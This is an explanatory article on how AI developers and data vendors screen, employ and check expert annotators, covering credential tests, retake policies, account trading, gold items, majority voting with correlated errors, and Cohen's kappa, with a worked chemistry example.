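# Quality control for expert-made AI data: in-house staff and contractor networks

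## What expert data is and how its makers are employed

Expert data is material that people with specialist knowledge produce for training or testing AI models. It consists of problems, answers, ratings of a model's answers, and the criteria behind those ratings. A chemist who writes and solves an exam question for a chatbot produces expert data, and so does a lawyer who marks a model's draft contract. The general word for these people is annotators, though their job titles include tutor, rater, tasker, and trainer. Some annotators work for the company that develops the model. Others work for, or through, a vendor, an outside company that sells data or annotation work to AI developers.

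Quality control means checking whether the answers are right, and whether the people who wrote them know the subject and did the work themselves. How a developer can check these things depends a good deal on who the annotator works for.

### From ratings to rubrics

The first popular chatbots learned from simpler data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the older vendors, hired thousands of people to write examples of helpful replies and to grade a model's replies. An annotator can grade quickly, for example by reading two answers and picking the better one. The grade reflects an overall impression and doesn't include reasons.

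According to *You Could Be Next*, Josh Dzieza's 2026 investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, people in the industry began to worry about a plateau around the start of 2025, because models trained on these grades had become very good at sounding smart but were still too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception because a computer can run a piece of code and check whether it compiles and prints what it should, so a model can improve by trial and error without a person judging every attempt.

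Financial analysis has no such test, and neither does most professional work. AI developers therefore set out to make tests, and by Dzieza's account they have collectively paid billions of dollars to professionals who write down in detail what a good piece of work in their field contains. The product is a rubric, a list of criteria, often with points, for grading an answer. A second person or another model can apply it to thousands of answers that its writer never saw. That brings chemistry or law closer to the programmer's situation, though only closer: a compiler does not misremember chemistry, and the author of a rubric may. (Dzieza's account rests largely on interviews with more than 30 workers and with people who had managed data companies, so the developers' own reasons come second-hand.)

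The problems have also become harder. A model learns little from problems it can already solve, so developers sometimes order "stumpers", which are requests that the current model fails at. Stumpers take a long time to find because it is hard to predict where a model will fail. A model may pass an advanced physics exam and then recommend changing between two train lines that don't connect. In projects that Mercor calls world-building, a team of lawyers or bankers plays the staff of an invented company for days and produces a hundred or more documents. A second team then uses the documents to look for office tasks that the model fails at.

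This work needs people who know the field, and they are paid accordingly. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, put the rate for specialists at $100 an hour or more. Axios' *New gig alert* mentions doctors and lawyers at Mercor, and former investment bankers reportedly working with OpenAI. However, the word "expert" is used broadly. Dzieza found one advertisement for an expert in the humour of North American teenagers.

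### One chemistry problem, step by step

In a hypothetical order, a developer requests 1,000 graded chemistry problems. One problem is to find the pH of hydrochloric acid at 10⁻⁸ moles per litre and 25 °C. (pH measures acidity; 7 is neutral, and lower values are more acidic.) This textbook exercise is far too easy for a real order in 2026, but it contains a trap that makes it easy to see what each step is for.

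A chemist writes the question, which serves as the prompt. If the order is for questions the current model can't answer correctly, the chemist also tries the question on that model to see whether it fails.

Next the chemist writes the reference answer, which the trade calls a "golden output". The quick method takes the negative logarithm of the acid's concentration and arrives at pH 8, which would make the acid alkaline. It ignores the water. Pure water supplies hydrogen ions of its own, about 10⁻⁷ moles per litre, ten times what this acid adds. The two sources also affect each other, so the chemist has to solve for them together. With C for the acid's concentration and K for the ion product of water, 10⁻¹⁴, the hydrogen ion concentration h satisfies h = C + K/h, which gives

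h = (C + √(C² + 4K)) / 2 ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁷,

and a pH of 6.98. Some projects also want a reasoning trace, in which the annotator explains every step in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

The chemist then writes a rubric, which might give four points for recognising that the water's own ions matter, three for an equation that includes both sources, and three for a final value between 6.97 and 6.99. An answer of 8 with no mention of water would score nothing.

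A reviewer, usually another annotator, checks the prompt, answer and rubric, and approves them or sends them back. On one Mercor project in Dzieza's report, hundreds of people were writing such sets at once, and each set took several hours before going to other workers for review. The vendor delivers the finished items, and the developer inspects some or all of them. The yield is the share of items that pass inspection and that the developer can use.

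The developer can use the problem to train a model or to test models. In training, the model attempts the problem many times, a grader (often another model) scores each attempt against the rubric, and the training procedure makes the patterns behind high-scoring attempts more likely. In a test, the developer keeps the problem out of training and uses the score to compare models. If the reference answer contains a mistake, training reinforces incorrect chemistry, and a model that gets the chemistry right in a test receives a lower score.

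Mistakes come in two sorts, and much of quality control turns on the difference. Random errors differ from one annotator to the next and partly cancel when someone combines the answers. Systematic errors are mistakes that annotators share, so combining the answers leaves them in place. With three chemists on the acid problem:

- Random: one chemist types 6.89 for 6.98, the other two write 6.98, and a majority vote gives the right answer.
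- Systematic: all three use a common shortcut, adding 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ and ignoring how the two sources affect each other, and the vote is unanimous for 6.96.

If three chemists each err independently on one problem in ten, the probability that at least two err on the same problem is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. Across the 1,000 problems ordered, taking the majority answer of three chemists instead of one chemist's answer cuts the expected number of wrong answers from 100 to at most 28. If all three make the same errors, all 100 wrong answers remain, and the chemists' agreement makes them look correct.

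### Three forms of employment

The steps from prompt to review are much the same whoever employs the chemist, but who has authority over the person doing them depends on the employer.

| | Direct employee | Employee of a vendor | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | xAI's tutors | GlobalLogic's raters for Google | Mercor's specialists |
| Who instructs | The developer's own staff | The vendor's team leads, to the developer's requirements | The network's project managers, for a client they do not name |
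| Who pays | The developer | The vendor | The network |
| Who inspects | The developer | The vendor, then the developer | Other contractors and the network, then the developer |
| Who dismisses | The developer | The vendor | The network, by removing the person from the project |

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, is the clearest case of an in-house team. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026), it set out that year to recruit its own accountants, scientists and even comedians, while its rivals typically relied on contractors from outside firms. xAI's *Chemistry Tutor* listing requires a master's degree or doctorate and offers $45 to $75 an hour in the United States, with health insurance and paid sick leave for eligible positions. The tutor chooses problems, writes detailed solutions, evaluates the model's responses and helps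 the technical staff improve the annotation software. In xAI's *Tutor* (2026) listing for competition mathematics, the duties run through most of the chain: writing problems, writing rubrics, grading solutions and checking proofs.

Direct employment also lets the developer decide when people work and how they learn the job. xAI's earlier *Chemistry Tutor* listing set hours of 9:00 to 5:30, on Pacific time for two weeks of training and local time after that. In July 2026 the company, by then calling itself SpaceXAI, advertised for an *Onboarding & Training Specialist* (2026) at $76,000 to $138,000 a year plus equity. Tutors who find an instruction unclear can also, at least in principle, ask the people who will train the model on their work.

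Vendor employees work for a company that the AI developer hires. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google (The Nation, 2025). In February 2025, during a dispute over union organising, GlobalLogic dismissed a task lead on a team of "super-raters" for Google's AI. The Alphabet Workers Union argued that Google's parent company, Alphabet, should make sure that vendors such as GlobalLogic respect their workers' legal rights (Fortune, 2025). The legal division of responsibility between developer and vendor is less settled. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) explains that the US labour board treated Google as a joint employer in a case about a different group, writers and design analysts at a unit of Accenture.

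Independent contractors usually come through an expert network, a company that keeps a large pool of specialists and hires them by the project. Examples include Mercor, Scale AI's Outlier, Surge AI's DataAnnotation, and the job-search platform Handshake, which began placing people in such work in 2025. Dzieza reports that one Mercor recruit signed a contract, agreed to a background check, installed monitoring software and joined a chat channel for a project already under way. The project stopped two days later, and a supervisor announced its cancellation within the week.

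That recruit never learned whose model the work was for. Managers speak only of "the client", and contractors who find out the name are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. The secrecy has an obvious commercial purpose, but it also means that a chemist may have to decide how strict a rubric should be without knowing what the model is for, and can ask only the network's managers.

Few workforces fit one column of the table. xAI's current listings offer the same tutor roles as full-time, part-time or contractor positions, and its contractors set their own hours. Business Insider's *Leadership changes hit the xAI team training Grok* reported that the team had more than 1,500 contract and full-time staff and that xAI had also briefly sent work to Scale AI. In-house jobs can also be temporary. The tutors xAI laid off in September 2025, of whom there were at least 500, had contracts that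 ran only to the end of November, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*.

The hours each expert works matter as much as their legal status. If each problem in the hypothetical order takes four hours, the order needs 4,000 hours of chemists' time before review. Ten full-time tutors could finish it in ten weeks. xAI suggests that most contractor projects involve at least ten hours a week, and at ten hours each, it would take forty people to finish in the same time. The developer or its vendor would then have to check the credentials of four times as many people and teach them what the rubric should contain.

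### How large the networks are

Expert networks advertise very large numbers, which may cover everyone in the network or only the people being paid. In November 2026, Foody, who runs Mercor, claimed "more than five million experts in our network" in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026). Three months earlier, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, a New York Times article by Lora Kelley in The Star (2026), had reported that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. Together, the two counts give roughly one paid contractor for every 167 experts in the network.

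The five million people Foody describes as getting paid to train models cannot all be doing so at any one time, because $4 million a day would come to 80 cents each. Split among 30,000 people, it comes to about $133 each, or two to three hours' pay at the rates xAI advertises for chemists. Those 30,000 are not all specialists either. On a single Mercor project that Dzieza describes, about 5,000 people tagged the contents of Instagram videos at $21 an hour.

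Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with master's degrees, doctorates or college degrees, a description that covers many people without the expertise developers want to buy. It had just over 1,300 employees of its own in May 2026, according to Axios. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) put xAI's team at hundreds of experts that June, shortly after the company paused hiring.

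Adding up the networks' membership counts would count many people several times. A screenwriter whose account appears in Longreads worked on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Recruiters also approach a wide range of people. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, Horgan (2026), a science journalist and declared opponent of AI, reproduces an unsolicited invitation to join Mercor's "Generalist Expert" network, whose members write prompts and reference answers and grade a model's general reasoning.

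The money in this market is easier to measure than the number of workers. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the year before. At $4 million a day, its payments to contractors would total about $1.5 billion over a full year. Dzieza counts about half a dozen AI companies that want expert data in bulk, with contracts worth tens of millions of dollars each. These figures don't measure how many qualified experts in a given field, such as chemistry, are available to work in a given month.

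## Checking who the expert is before work begins

The vendor or the developer first has to decide who may write the problems. Expert networks usually check applicants' credentials and identity, interview them (now often with an AI system), test them in their subject and give them one or more trial tasks. The order varies. At Mercor, the AI interview comes first, and the identity and background checks follow once someone has been selected for a project, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm.

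The time each check takes explains much of this ordering. Suppose that 1,000 people (an invented number) apply to work on the hypothetical chemistry order. A trial problem from every applicant would take 4,000 hours, as long as the order itself. Twenty-minute AI interviews would take about 333 hours of the applicants' time and very little of anyone else's. So the quicker checks come first, and problems arise when a vendor relies on them to settle something they can't.

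### Credentials and interviews

A credential check confirms only that a university awarded a degree to someone of that name, not that the person remembers the material or ever worked on the relevant part of it. A chemist with a doctorate in polymer synthesis may still give a wrong answer about very dilute acid, and few doctorates involve writing rubrics.

Skills are easier to exaggerate than degrees. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two field experiments at micro1, a company that sells AI interviews and also supplies expert data. About 21 percent of the people who completed the interview for a junior programming job had listed at least one required skill that the AI found no sign of.

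The micro1 AI interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes. It covers each skill the job requires, includes follow-up questions based on the answers, and produces a report for a human recruiter. In one experiment, all 1,108 candidates completed the interview, and random assignment determined whether the recruiter saw the report or only the résumé and an automated résumé score. Hiring managers, who didn't know which group each finalist came from, passed 46 percent of those chosen with the report and 29 percent of the others. The other experiment used the interview in a live recruitment drive with 34,493 applicants, and the pass rate was 20 percentage points higher for finalists from the AI interview group.

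These estimates are imprecise. Their standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of roughly 1 to 34 points for the experiment with 1,108 candidates and −3 to 43 points for the live drive. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1. The only measure of success was another interview, and nobody tracked how well the recruits worked.

The interview helped most with junior candidates, who are not the people expert networks most want. Aka and colleagues measured how often a statistical model gave a higher rank to a candidate who later passed than to one who later failed. Adding the interview raised that figure from 62 to 79 percent for junior roles and from 78 to 86 percent for the rest. An independent expert who scored 60 recorded interviews agreed with the AI on 96 percent of skills, but the comparison covered only whether the candidate had shown any proficiency at all, which is easier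 to judge than whether a specialist is good or mediocre.

Three quarters of the applicants whom micro1 invited to its AI interview never completed it. Education and experience explained almost none of the dropout, and the researchers suspect that completion mostly reflects how much someone wants a job. They also cite a trial in which a different AI interview put off the most qualified applicants in particular, which is a concern for a network that wants to recruit practising surgeons.

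In a field experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), applicants interviewed by an AI were 12 percent more likely to get a job offer, and the people hired were no less productive. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, and human recruiters made the hiring decisions (ERE, *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study*, 2025). This is some evidence in favour of AI interviews in general, but it doesn't show whether an AI interviewer can judge an expert such as a chemist.

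### How OpenAI screened people in 2022 and 2025

OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, looked quite different. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. It selected the people who produced its training data on four criteria:

- agreement with OpenAI's researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings (soft cutoff: 75 percent);
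- agreement with the researchers when ranking a model's answers by quality (also 75 percent);
- the quality of the candidate's own answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7 (soft cutoff: 6);
- the candidate's own account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech.

None of the four concerned a degree or knowledge of a subject. The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, while a separate group that OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without the screening test agreed 77.3 percent of the time. The screening didn't raise agreement, but this isn't strong evidence against it, because OpenAI was testing for sensitivity to what might offend different groups, and people alert to this may well disagree more about borderline answers. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the example of the three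 chemists who all write 6.96 shows.

By 2025 OpenAI was asking much more of its experts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. The task writers needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

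Expert graders on GDPval agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. The figure isn't directly comparable with InstructGPT's, because a GDPval grader spent over an hour on each comparison and might be judging a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Still, it is a reason to doubt that better credentials eliminate disagreement.

### Subject tests and trial tasks

A subject test measures what applicants know. For the hypothetical order, the acid problem would work as a test question because the wrong answers 8 and 6.96 each point to a particular mistake.

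Such tests can be strict. For *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), researchers asked crowd workers to compare model answers in ten examples and give reasons. They kept people who agreed with the in-house annotators more than 85 percent of the time, then dropped anyone whose reasons made no sense. Of 1,000 applicants, 29 passed. Using the same platform's badge for experienced workers had cost more without significantly improving quality.

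Checking applicants' answers against those of in-house staff is only as reliable as the staff's answers. If the chemist who wrote the answer key used the shortcut, applicants who give the correct answer, 6.98, fail, while those who write 6.96 pass. The developer then recruits people who make the same systematic error as the chemist.

People can also pass short tests by luck. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, used tests of ten items with two possible answers each, and the pass mark was usually eight. Someone who guesses every answer has a 5.5 percent chance of getting at least eight right. Someone who is right on 70 percent of items passes 38 percent of the time, and someone who is right on 90 percent passes 93 percent of the time. All three PhDs who took the test passed, and 24 of 33 crowd workers passed a simplified version. Both versions covered risks in tutoring conversations,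 so passing was little evidence of how well someone knew chemistry.

In *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (2020), workers who had passed a test did more accurate work even when the test covered a different task. The researchers suggested that such tests may pick out diligent people as well as skilled ones. Diligence helps, but it doesn't replace knowledge of a subject such as chemistry.

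A trial task is the check that most resembles the job. The applicant writes a prompt, reference answer and rubric under the project's instructions, and a reviewer checks whether another person could apply the rubric. Handshake may ask recruits for a practice task that its staff review, a quiz on the training material, or a written test, depending on the project. A trial can't show whether the applicant will stay careful, which is one reason to mix gold items (tasks with known answers) into later work.

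The trial can't come too early, because it takes many hours of work. If 260 of the 1,000 chemists passed a subject test and each then wrote one trial problem, the trials would take 1,040 hours, about a quarter of the time the order itself requires.

Contractor networks often save money at this stage by not paying recruits. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews, reports that Outlier workers in several countries said their training time was mostly unpaid. One British recruit counted 12 hours of unpaid training and 36 hours of paid work. An unpaid trial favours people with time to spare, and specialists with other offers are the most likely to leave.

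Applicants might wonder whether the tests are used to get free data. The journalists Arends and Cleary (2026), in *How AI Hype Masks the Exploitation of African Workers*, started with that theory but dropped it after eight months, when they learned that the tests for AI tutors are standardised. But applicants can share the questions on a standardised test with each other.

### How retakes change who gets in

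Even a fairly good test lets in many unqualified people when most applicants are unqualified. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants can write a correct advanced problem unaided and 800 can't. If 90 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the others pass, the vendor admits 180 qualified people and 80 unqualified ones, so 31 percent of those admitted are unqualified.

Now suppose applicants who fail can try again, up to three attempts in all, and that the attempts are independent. A qualified applicant fails all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so nearly all 200 get in. An unqualified applicant fails all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so 27.1 percent of the 800 get in, or about 217 people. The qualified share of those admitted falls to 48 percent. The last column of the table below assumes that the vendor chooses its writers at random from those admitted and divides the 1,000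 problems equally among them.

| Attempts allowed | Qualified admitted | Unqualified admitted | Qualified share | Expected problems by unqualified writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 308 |
| 3 | 200 | 217 | 48% | 520 |
| 4 | 200 | 275 | 42% | 579 |

Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate how much retakes help applicants. Someone who doesn't know that water supplies its own hydrogen ions probably still won't know it on a retake, and if every repeat came out the same, retakes would change nothing. But retakes can also help more than independence implies, because an applicant who has seen the questions can look up the answers.

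The row for four attempts matches Mercor's policy, which allows up to three retakes after the original interview. Mercor asks applicants to save the retakes for technical problems, according to its *AI interview* help page. Hiring managers can see how many retakes a person has used, and they should check because later passes are weaker evidence of skill. In the example, 69 percent of those who pass on the first attempt are qualified, compared with 20 percent of those who pass on the second and under 3 percent of those who pass on the third.

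Most published retake rules are stricter. According to Mercor's *Assessments* page, most of its other tests allow one submission, and a single result can count for several roles. This saves a good chemist from sitting the same test twice, but it also carries a lucky pass from one project to the next. Handshake mostly offers no retakes and generally considers exceptions only after a documented fault. At Alignerr, another network, support staff can reset an AI interview after a technical problem but can't reset a labelling test, according to Arya, in *Can I retake an interview or assessment if I had technical issues?* Outlier's *Contributor Facing FAQs* also rule out retakes, but the text is on a demonstration site for help-desk software, so it may not be the current rule. Outside the AI data trade, the recruiter Crossover usually allows one attempt every six months because people get better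 at taking the test without improving at the skill, according to its page *Can I retake an assessment if I don't pass?*

Adding a different test can improve screening more than tightening the retake rule. Suppose applicants must pass two independent tests, each as accurate as the one in the example, with one attempt at each. Then 162 qualified and 8 unqualified people get in, and the qualified share rises to 95 percent. The vendor also turns away 38 qualified chemists, which is a bigger problem when the specialty is rare.

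### Accounts that change hands

These results are tied to an account, but the developer wants to know about the person using it. The usual identity check compares an official document with a recent selfie. *Persona Identity Verification*, by Elle, describes this check for Persona, the service Mercor uses. The check establishes who opened the account, but not who does the work a month later.

Networks often pay different rates in different countries, which makes an American or European account valuable to someone elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by the reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, describes groups on Facebook and WhatsApp that trade in verified accounts, most often for Outlier. Bird and Schepers joined the groups under invented names.

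The reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members under the name "Bartolome", using a Spanish phone number. A man calling himself Felix asked for Bartolome's personal details to open an Outlier account in that name, and claimed to get ten such accounts ready for work every day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. They then tried to buy an account. A seller called Rehan offered one for $70 that would supposedly earn $35 an hour. They paid the $70 and a further $30. He then demanded another $50, and they never received an account.

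In a second experiment, the reporters posed as "Tudor", an account holder offering 40 percent of the account's earnings to someone who would do the work. Six people in Kenya discussed the offer. One said he was skilled in maths, chemistry and biology, and that the owner of a Canadian account was already paying him half of its earnings. Another claimed to run a team for maths, physics and chemistry, and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

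Reporters asked Outlier several questions, including whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier didn't answer them directly. It said in a statement that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting, that it uses behavioural signals and fraud detection, and that it investigates flagged accounts and deactivates them when necessary. Workers in Europe had noticed the company getting stricter.

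The investigation doesn't show how common the trade is. The reporters never obtained a working account, and nearly everyone they spoke to was trying to sell something. But two of the men in Kenya produced images of accounts they said they had worked on, which is some evidence beyond their word. The people doing the work may also be good at it. The records would show a verified expert whether a developer received correct chemistry from someone whose degree nobody checked or nonsense under a real PhD's name.

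Rules alone don't solve this. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid misleading the platform about location or identity, and Handshake's *Identity verification and account authenticity* policy requires the verified account holder to do all the work. Repeating the identity check is more promising. Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research and AI tasks, requires face scans from time to time after sign-up and freezes the account of anyone who doesn't complete one in time. Prolific claims that this stops people from sharing or selling accounts. AlgorithmWatch saw Prolific accounts advertised for sale, but sellers don't always deliver the accounts they advertise, as Rehan's customers learn.

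### Recruits who never get the work

The workforce a network advertises can differ from the one that does the work, even without fraud. In a 2025 investigation for Africa Uncensored, Arends and Cleary collected more than 5,770 job advertisements that Mindrift, a network owned by the data company Toloka, had posted in four months. The advertisements had only 238 different job titles. Recruits, some with graduate degrees, described waiting weeks or months for a task after they were admitted. One spent nearly three months on tests and then another month without work. Another said the same few people kept getting the tasks.

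Mindrift replied that the supply of tasks fluctuates and that it needs a large pool because people typically work only a few hours a week. Its website gives the example of a client who suddenly wants 50 cybersecurity experts. Keeping a large pool is reasonable for an expert network, but it means the pool's credentials don't describe the people who worked on a given order.

The sociologist Casilli goes further in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, accusing Scale AI of using recruits' credentials as "window dressing" for investors. He writes that thousands of highly credentialed recruits sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. He also cites leaked documents about hiring without proper vetting at Scale AI. But the investigation he credits for the idle recruits is mainly about Mindrift, and it documents the waiting without establishing who did the work instead. AlgorithmWatch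 heard similar complaints about long waits from workers at Scale AI's Outlier, so there is evidence of idle recruits at both companies, but the claim that cheaper workers replaced them is still Casilli's inference.

A developer can protect itself by asking for the qualifications of the people who wrote and reviewed each item, instead of a profile of the network. Networks that don't tell contractors who their clients are may be just as reluctant to name contractors to clients, but an anonymous identifier with a verified degree and test result would be enough.

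### Hiring chemists directly

A developer that hires its own chemists can call a former supervisor, have its staff question the candidate for an afternoon, and treat the first weeks of employment as a trial. Employees can't easily hand the job to someone else when colleagues know their face and voice, and doing so is even harder if they work in the office. The developer loses some of that protection with remote staff, who seem to include some of xAI's tutors.

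Direct hiring is slow. Contrary Research puts the average time to fill a post at about 63.5 days across all types of jobs. A developer starting with no chemists might therefore spend nine weeks hiring ten of them for the hypothetical order, which would give them ten weeks of work.

In-house hiring covers few specialties. OpenAI worked with vendors on GDPval, which needed 30 tasks from each of its 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. If writing a task takes about as long as doing it, 30 tasks would take one person 210 hours, or a little over five weeks of full-time work. Few specialists would leave a career for a job that short.

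## Measuring accuracy with known answers and repeated labels

A chemist who passes every admission check can still grade carelessly weeks later, so the developer or vendor has to keep measuring accuracy during the work. It can give annotators tasks whose answers it already knows, or give the same task to several people and compare the results.

Both methods work best when a task has only a few possible answers. Two chemists who each write a hard problem will write different ones, which isn't evidence that either made a mistake. But if they disagree about whether the same model answer is acceptable, at least one of them is wrong. The examples below therefore assume that the chemists in the hypothetical order also grade one model answer to each of the 1,000 problems as acceptable or unacceptable.

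### Gold items

A gold item is a task that looks like ordinary work but has a known answer. A grader who gets 18 of 20 gold items right has a measured accuracy of 90 percent, but this is a rough estimate. If a grader's true accuracy is p, the standard error of the score on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.9 and n = 20, this is 0.067, or about 7 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true accuracy of a grader who scores 18 out of 20 is 68 to 99 percent.

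This makes it risky to dismiss people on the basis of 20 items. A vendor that removed every grader who got fewer than 17 right would lose 13 percent of the graders whose true accuracy is 90 percent and keep 23 percent of those whose true accuracy is 75 percent. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take 100 gold items per person.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. If 40 contractors grade 25 answers each, the rule gives five gold items per person and 200 in total, with a standard error of 13 points for a grader who is 90 percent accurate. If ten employees grade 100 answers each, it gives ten per person and 100 in total, with a standard error of 9 points. The smaller team needs half as many gold items, and the developer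 gets a more precise estimate of each member's accuracy.

Gold items also have to be hard enough to distinguish strong experts from weak ones. In data from a crowdsourcing platform, *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good workers did significantly better than poor ones on harder tasks, but there was very little difference on easy ones. If the gold items were all textbook questions, a chemist who can grade only those correctly would look as good as one who can also grade harder ones.

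Hard gold items are expensive because an expert usually has to make them by hand. Experts can also get them wrong, and Beck (2023), in *Quality aspects of annotated data*, warns that people rely too much on expert labels when they assume the labels are a gold standard. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a way to save work by altering items that annotators have already labelled, using a manual audit to decide on the alterations. In chemistry, someone might take a correct solution, change one equilibrium constant, and see which graders notice.

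Contractors can identify gold items by comparing notes. If each ordinary item goes to one grader and each gold item goes to everyone, any item that two graders have seen is probably gold. Contractors on the same project may share a chat channel, which makes comparing easy. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* cites earlier research on this kind of collusion. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that workers notice and flag gold items that come from a small pool and keep repeating.

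That research concerns crowd workers, but employees would have the same problem for a different reason, which is that they stay long enough to see every gold item. At one gold item a day, a pool of 50 lasts a full-time tutor ten weeks, the same time ten tutors need to write the 1,000 problems. After that, the tutor is answering from memory. Colleagues also talk about memorable problems, and some of them may have written the gold items. If each new item takes four hours, replacing the pool would take another 200 hours, equal to 5 percent of the time spent writing the order.

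A poor score can lead a manager to retrain someone, send work back or end the person's involvement. These responses do more good early. Quality is commonly checked after data collection, but *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, describes a better practice in which annotators pass a set of gold items before they start and managers monitor agreement in real time.

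### Majority votes and shared errors

The developer doesn't need to know the answer in advance if several people judge the same item. Suppose three annotators decide whether an answer is acceptable, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 89.6 percent of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). For the 1,000 model answers, using three graders instead of one would cut the expected number of wrong grades from 200 to 104, at three times the cost.

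Shared errors can remove almost all of this gain. Suppose one answer in five contains a trap, and each annotator correctly judges 20 percent of the trap answers and 95 percent of the others. Each annotator is still right on 80 percent of all answers.

| | Independent errors | Shared traps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one annotator | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 89.6% | 81.5% |
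| Accuracy of a majority of five | 94.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of unanimous three-person verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 13% |

When the items include traps, going from three annotators to five makes the result slightly less accurate. A very large panel would get nearly every trap wrong and nearly everything else right, so its accuracy would be 80 percent, no better than one person's. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

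The same paper gives a formula for the effect of correlated errors. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of ρ, the combined vote of n voters varies about as much as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent by this measure to about ten independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine AI models. In the main experiment, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 94 percent for independent voters and 71.8 percent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong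 9.1 percent of the time.

Kohli also estimated that ten human votes, sampled from the 100 people's answers, were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. People shared fewer mistakes than the models did, but still enough to reduce the panel's value by about half. These estimates come from general language tasks, and specialists who learned from the same textbooks might share more errors.

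Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, so on about 14 percent the vote missed a right answer that some model had given. A developer that replaces its second and third chemists with models may gain less extra accuracy than it expects.

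*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by the difficulty of the item, by the annotator's lasting tendencies and by temporary lapses, such as those due to tiredness. A vote is good at removing lapses, since three people are unlikely to lose concentration on the same item, but bad at removing errors that come from the item itself. In one of the paper's examples, two annotators make the same mistake on an ambiguous claim about coffee and depression.

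To tell a one-time mistake from a lasting tendency, a manager needs the same person to judge the same item twice. This is easy to arrange with employees, who will still be there next month. But an expert who remembers the item may repeat the earlier answer.

It isn't obvious whether employees or contractors make more independent errors. Ten employees who had the same two weeks of training may all have learned the same mistake from the trainer. Contractors with varied backgrounds have less reason to make the same mistakes in chemistry, but they all read the same project instructions, and an ambiguous instruction can mislead all of them. A developer can reduce the risk of shared errors by choosing people who trained elsewhere to do the second grading.

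### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders can agree often without being much good. If both accept almost everything, they will agree on most answers even if neither reads them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

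Suppose two chemists grade the same 200 answers, and each calls 160 of them acceptable.

| | Second chemist: acceptable | Second chemist: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First chemist: acceptable | 145 | 15 |
| First chemist: unacceptable | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 170 answers, so pₒ = 0.85. If each accepted 80 percent of the answers at random, they would both accept 64 percent and both reject 4 percent, which makes pₑ = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.53. It is so much lower than 0.85 because, as the table shows, the second chemist accepts 15 of the 40 answers that the first rejects. This disagreement is serious if the developer mainly wants to catch bad answers.

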